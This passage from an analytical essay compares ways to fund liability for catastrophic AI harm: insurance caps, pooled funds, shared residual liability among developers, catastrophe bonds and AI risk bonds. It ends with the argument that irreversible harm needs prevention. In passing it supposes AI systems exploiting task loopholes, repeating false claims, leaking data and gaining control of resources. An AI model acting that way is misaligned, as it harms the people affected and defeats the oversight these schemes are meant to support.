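| 1.5 | $30 million | $22 billion | $464 billion | $2.2 trillion |
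| 1 | $190 million | $100 billion | $10 trillion | $100 trillion |
| 0.5 | $181 billion | $10 trillion | $82 quadrillion | $82 quadrillion |

A $500 million cap would override almost all of these figures. Every developer in the table would buy $500 million of cover, regardless of the estimated probability. That amount would still exceed the expected harm in the first two rows.

For AI the actual cover might be smaller, because the cap falls to whatever the market offers at a reasonable price. The largest policy for AI errors mentioned so far has a limit of $50 million. Under the launch rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, the government also covers claims that insurers usually exclude, if cover for them is not commercially available at reasonable rates. That provision would matter more for AI than it does for rockets, because insurers have already written thousands of exclusions for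 generative AI. If Congress copied the launch rules for AI, taxpayers could end up paying such claims from the first dollar.

Bank regulators also use a probability cut-off, but they keep it separate from the expected loss. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, gives the standard formula for expected loss. A bank multiplies the probability that a borrower defaults by the share of the loan it would lose and by the amount outstanding. A 1% chance of losing 40% of a $1 million loan is an expected loss of $4,000. The bank covers this through the interest it charges and the provisions it sets aside. Its capital covers losses beyond the average, up to a level that losses should exceed only once in 1,000 years.

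Nagaraj and Lee adapt the formula to AI agents by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the damage spreads. Their expected harm corresponds to p × D. A stake of that size equals what a bank would charge to cover its expected losses, but it is used like the capital a bank holds as a cushion against larger ones. In the running case, a cushion set at the one-in-1,000 level would be $998 billion on top of the $2 billion of expected harm.

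### A common fund for mines

The Australian state of Queensland collects small payments from many mining companies into a common fund, which can pay for cleaning up a site if a company fails to do it. Each company pays a percentage of its site's estimated clean-up cost, and the percentage depends on the company's risk rating. The company doesn't have to lock up the full cost, but it doesn't get its contributions back.

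Pooling works when there are many separate risks, each small compared with the fund. In an invented example, 1,000 mines would each cost $50 million to clean up, and each has a 1% chance a year of being abandoned. If every company pays 1% of its clean-up cost a year, or $500,000, the fund takes in $500 million. On average, ten mines are abandoned a year, and cleaning them up costs the same $500 million. With another $300 million in reserve, the fund can pay for 16 abandoned mines, which is enough in about 97 years out of 100.

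For N independent firms, each with a small probability p of failure, the typical swing in the yearly cost, as a share of the average, is about

1 / √(N × p)

For the mines this is 1/√10, or 32%. For five AI developers, each with a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, it is 1/√0.01, or 1,000%. The developers' fund would pay nothing in nearly every year, and in the remaining years it would owe a hundred times its income.

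Five developers each paying $2 billion a year would contribute $10 billion annually. Without interest, the fund would take 100 years to reach $1 trillion, enough to cover a single catastrophe. If each developer's 0.2% annual risk stays constant and the risks are independent, there is a 63% chance that a catastrophe happens before then. With 4% interest, the fund would reach $1 trillion in about 41 years, and the chance of a catastrophe before then would still be about one in three.

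The government could lend the fund the difference and collect repayments from the developers. But if the catastrophe happened early, 4% interest on a $1 trillion loan would be $40 billion a year, four times what the developers pay in, so the fund would never repay the loan. To shrink the debt, each of the five developers would have to contribute more than $8 billion a year, and one of them would probably be bankrupt.

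The contributions could still make developers safer, like the non-refundable charge discussed earlier, provided that the ratings follow each developer's risk.

The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent. Mine failures come close to this, although a slump in the price of coal could bankrupt several owners at once. Failures at AI developers may be less independent. Nagaraj and Lee model a fleet of agents that all run on the same AI model, so a single flaw affects all of them. In their model, this shared risk has a floor that stays the same however large the fleet grows. The five developers sell different models, so the result does not apply to them directly. But they use similar training methods, read each other's research and may depend on the same software, so some of their risk is probably shared.

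Suppose half of each developer's 0.2% comes from a flaw common to all five, and each would do $1 trillion of damage if it went wrong. The expected harm is still $10 billion a year, but a shared failure would cost $5 trillion, or 500 years of contributions. A sixth developer with the same flaw would add $2 billion a year to the fund and $1 trillion to the cost of a shared failure.

### Making rivals pay the rest

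Friedman proposes a pool that collects nothing in advance, which he calls shared residual liability. If one AI company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the other frontier companies would have to cover the rest, with larger shares for the riskier ones. He takes the idea from the state associations that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

A company may be more careless if its rivals pay for the damage it causes. Friedman's main answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which the others pay only once the responsible company has nothing left. He notes a drawback: a company close to an important safety discovery could collapse, and its staff and technology could go to less scrupulous competitors. As alternatives, he suggests a fixed dollar trigger or treating the others' payments as loans that the company has to repay.

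Suppose each of the five developers has $100 billion available. After a $1 trillion catastrophe, victims could collect up to $500 billion, instead of $100 billion from the responsible company alone. All five developers would be wiped out, including the careful ones. The risk-based shares would matter only in smaller disasters, where the developers would not all have to pay everything they had. With a loss of $200 billion, the responsible company would pay the first $100 billion and the other four would split the rest according to their shares.

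The scheme does not change the developer's reason to make its own system safer. With or without it, the developer loses $100 billion if its system causes the catastrophe, so halving its own 0.2% yearly risk still saves it $100 million a year in expected liability. But the scheme also gives it a reason to care about the other companies' safety, because it now loses $100 billion if any of the five fails. The yearly chance of that is about 1%, so a safety tool that halved the risk at all five companies would save it $500 million a year. Friedman argues on these grounds that companies would share safety tools, inspect each other and agree on common standards. He compares the insurance they might set up together to the mutual funds through which large American law firms insure themselves, and he would write an antitrust exemption into the statute to allow the agreements.

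He also hopes that tying the companies' fortunes together would slow the race between them, but Tan's model of two racing players suggests that shared liability can remove a reason to wait. Under ordinary liability, only the player that deploys first can lose its assets, which gives each player some reason to hold back. With $100 billion at stake and a 0.2% risk, this raises the smallest prize worth racing for from about $1 billion to $1.2 billion. Under shared residual liability, the player that waits also loses its $100 billion if the other's system fails, so the threshold falls back to $1 billion. Friedman's scheme can therefore slow the race only if the companies can stop each other, for instance through a binding safety agreement.

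The scheme also works only if a court holds the first company liable, as Friedman acknowledges. The money is only promised, and a catastrophe bad enough to bankrupt one AI company would lower the value of the rest just when they had to pay.

### Selling the risk to investors

With a catastrophe bond, investors rather than the developer provide the money in advance. Insurers have long used these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. A separate legal entity holds the investors' money in safe assets, and the insurer, called the sponsor, pays them a yearly coupon. If a defined disaster happens, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for it, and the investors lose that amount. Otherwise they get their money back when the bond expires.

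AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) applies this to frontier AI. The coupon in its proposal is the expected loss, as a percentage of the investors' money, plus the same percentage times a "risk multiple" that rewards investors for uncertainty. Multiples for existing catastrophe bonds have been about 2 to 5. For AI the proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6:

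2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of investors' money. This is the proposed starting point, with $3 billion to $5 billion envisaged within years.

In this arrangement, p × D is part of the price, and the collateral equals the full amount of cover. Covering the full $1 trillion in the running case would require $1 trillion from investors. The expected loss would be $2 billion a year, so with the same multiples the developer would pay between $10 billion and $14 billion a year. Paying $2 billion a year would buy between about $143 billion and $200 billion of cover, while a $2 billion deposit provides $2 billion. These figures assume that the multiple stays the same for a 0.2% risk. That is generous to the developer, because AI Frontiers notes that investors charge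 more when they can't model a risk well.

Investors may also dislike this risk in particular. They like hurricane bonds because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. An AI catastrophe would probably bring down technology shares, so investors would lose on their bonds and shares at once. AI Frontiers suggests that some would combine the bond with a bet against those shares. Under the proposal, if nobody bought at a plausible price, that would count as a sign that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume, though investors may simply be unable to judge it.

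When investors pay for the disaster, the developer has less to lose from causing one, so its incentive to be careful has to come from the coupon. AI Frontiers would add a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of each developer's safety practices. The risk multiple also makes the incentive stronger than a coupon equal to the expected loss would. The precaution that costs $200 million a year halves p from 0.2% to 0.1%. With a multiple of 4, this lowers the coupon from 1% to 0.5% of the cover, so the precaution pays for itself once the developer carries $40 billion of cover. That cover costs $400 million a year before the precaution. The $38.5 billion deposit considered earlier cost about $2 billion a year and gave the developer a reason to take the precaution only if the regulator reset the deposit.

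For this to work, the index has to reflect the better monitoring, and the government has to make the cover compulsory, because a developer with $100 billion has no financial reason to insure $1 trillion of other people's losses. AI Frontiers mentions a licensing condition like those for nuclear plants. Investors would also have to put up $40 billion for each developer, eight times the proposal's highest forecast for the whole market.

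Choosing what triggers payment is also difficult. Paying after a court award is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but somebody has to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. Paying when AI losses across the industry pass a threshold avoids arguments about whose system was responsible, but it weakens each developer's incentive to prevent harm. AI Frontiers suggests a mixture in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court later decides who receives it.

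A related proposal, for AI Risk Bonds, lets the developer choose the trigger. These bonds would cover misbehaviour by present-day systems, such as exploiting loopholes in a task or repeating false claims, but not extinction. Accredited auditors would rate each system and its trigger. Investors would accept a lower yield for a system that does more good on average or behaves more predictably, so disclosure alone could make borrowing cheaper. The hope is that investors will also punish weak triggers.

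They have little reason to do so when a trigger is too narrow, because they lose their money when it fires. If r is what a safe asset pays back per dollar and π is the chance of a payout, an investor who cares only about the average needs a promised return of

R = r / (1 − π)

If the safe interest rate is 4%, a bond whose trigger has a 1% chance of firing must yield about 5.05%, while one with a trigger so narrow that it has a 0.2% chance of firing must yield 4.21%. The developer would therefore pay less interest on a bond that hardly ever pays victims. An auditor or regulator would have to set a minimum standard for triggers, although the proposal relies on the market to do this.

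The table compares how much money would be available after a $1 trillion catastrophe under each arrangement. It assumes five developers with $100 billion each, no interest, and a catastrophe after ten years of contributions to the pool.

| Arrangement | Money available | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-harm deposit | $2 billion | The responsible developer |
| Worst-case bond | $1 trillion, if anyone could post it | The responsible developer |
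| Launch-style insurance | Up to $500 million, plus about $4 billion | Insurers, then taxpayers |
| Pool of five developers | $100 billion | All contributors |
| Shared residual liability | Up to $500 billion | All five developers |
| Catastrophe bond at its proposed starting size | Up to $500 million | Investors |

### Harm that money cannot undo

Nagaraj and Lee raise an objection that applies to every row of the table. They argue that a financial cushion makes sense only if the loss has three properties, and that harm by AI agents can lack all of them. First, the losses need a common unit. An agent might leak customer records, send money to the wrong account and break a regulation in one session, and there is no defensible way to convert these harms into one another. Second, a dollar of the cushion has to offset a dollar of loss wherever it arises. The safeguards around an AI agent aren't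 interchangeable in this way, because an hour of human review can't be converted into the ability to reverse a payment. Third, money must be able to repair the loss afterwards. No reserve can un-leak a dataset or undo an attack that destroyed infrastructure.

The paper concludes that a cushion is the wrong tool for irreversible harm and that only prevention works. Prevention here means making the harmful action impossible, for example by never giving the agent the permissions it would need. The paper supports this with a theorem that if an agent exceeds an acceptable limit on irreversible harm, no amount of spending on detection or recovery will bring it back within the limit. The theorem assumes that human review can't intercept an irreversible action before it takes effect, which is plausible for an agent that acts in milliseconds but less so for one that needs a person to approve each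 large payment.

The first point is a fair criticism of D when applied to a stake. The $1 trillion in the running case can stand for 100,000 deaths at $10 million each or for a ruined power grid with no deaths, and a regulator that adds these together has made a value judgement. The third point holds for deaths, because a full-loss bond could pay each of the 100,000 families $10 million without bringing anyone back. But much of the damage from a large disaster is repairable, and people who have lost homes or incomes would be much better off with the money.

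The objection doesn't rule out deterrence, which works before the harm. A developer deciding whether to give an agent access to a power grid can fear losing its money even if that money could never repair the grid. The objection does affect the choice of trigger, since a regulator that wants prevention can make the developer forfeit its stake for failing to take a precaution. A developer might certify, for example, that its agent holds no credentials for any grid's control systems, and lose its stake if an inspector finds some. Suppose keeping the credentials is worth $500 million to the developer, and the inspector would find them 90% of the time and never accuse the developer falsely. By the stopping condition, the stake has to be at least $556 million.
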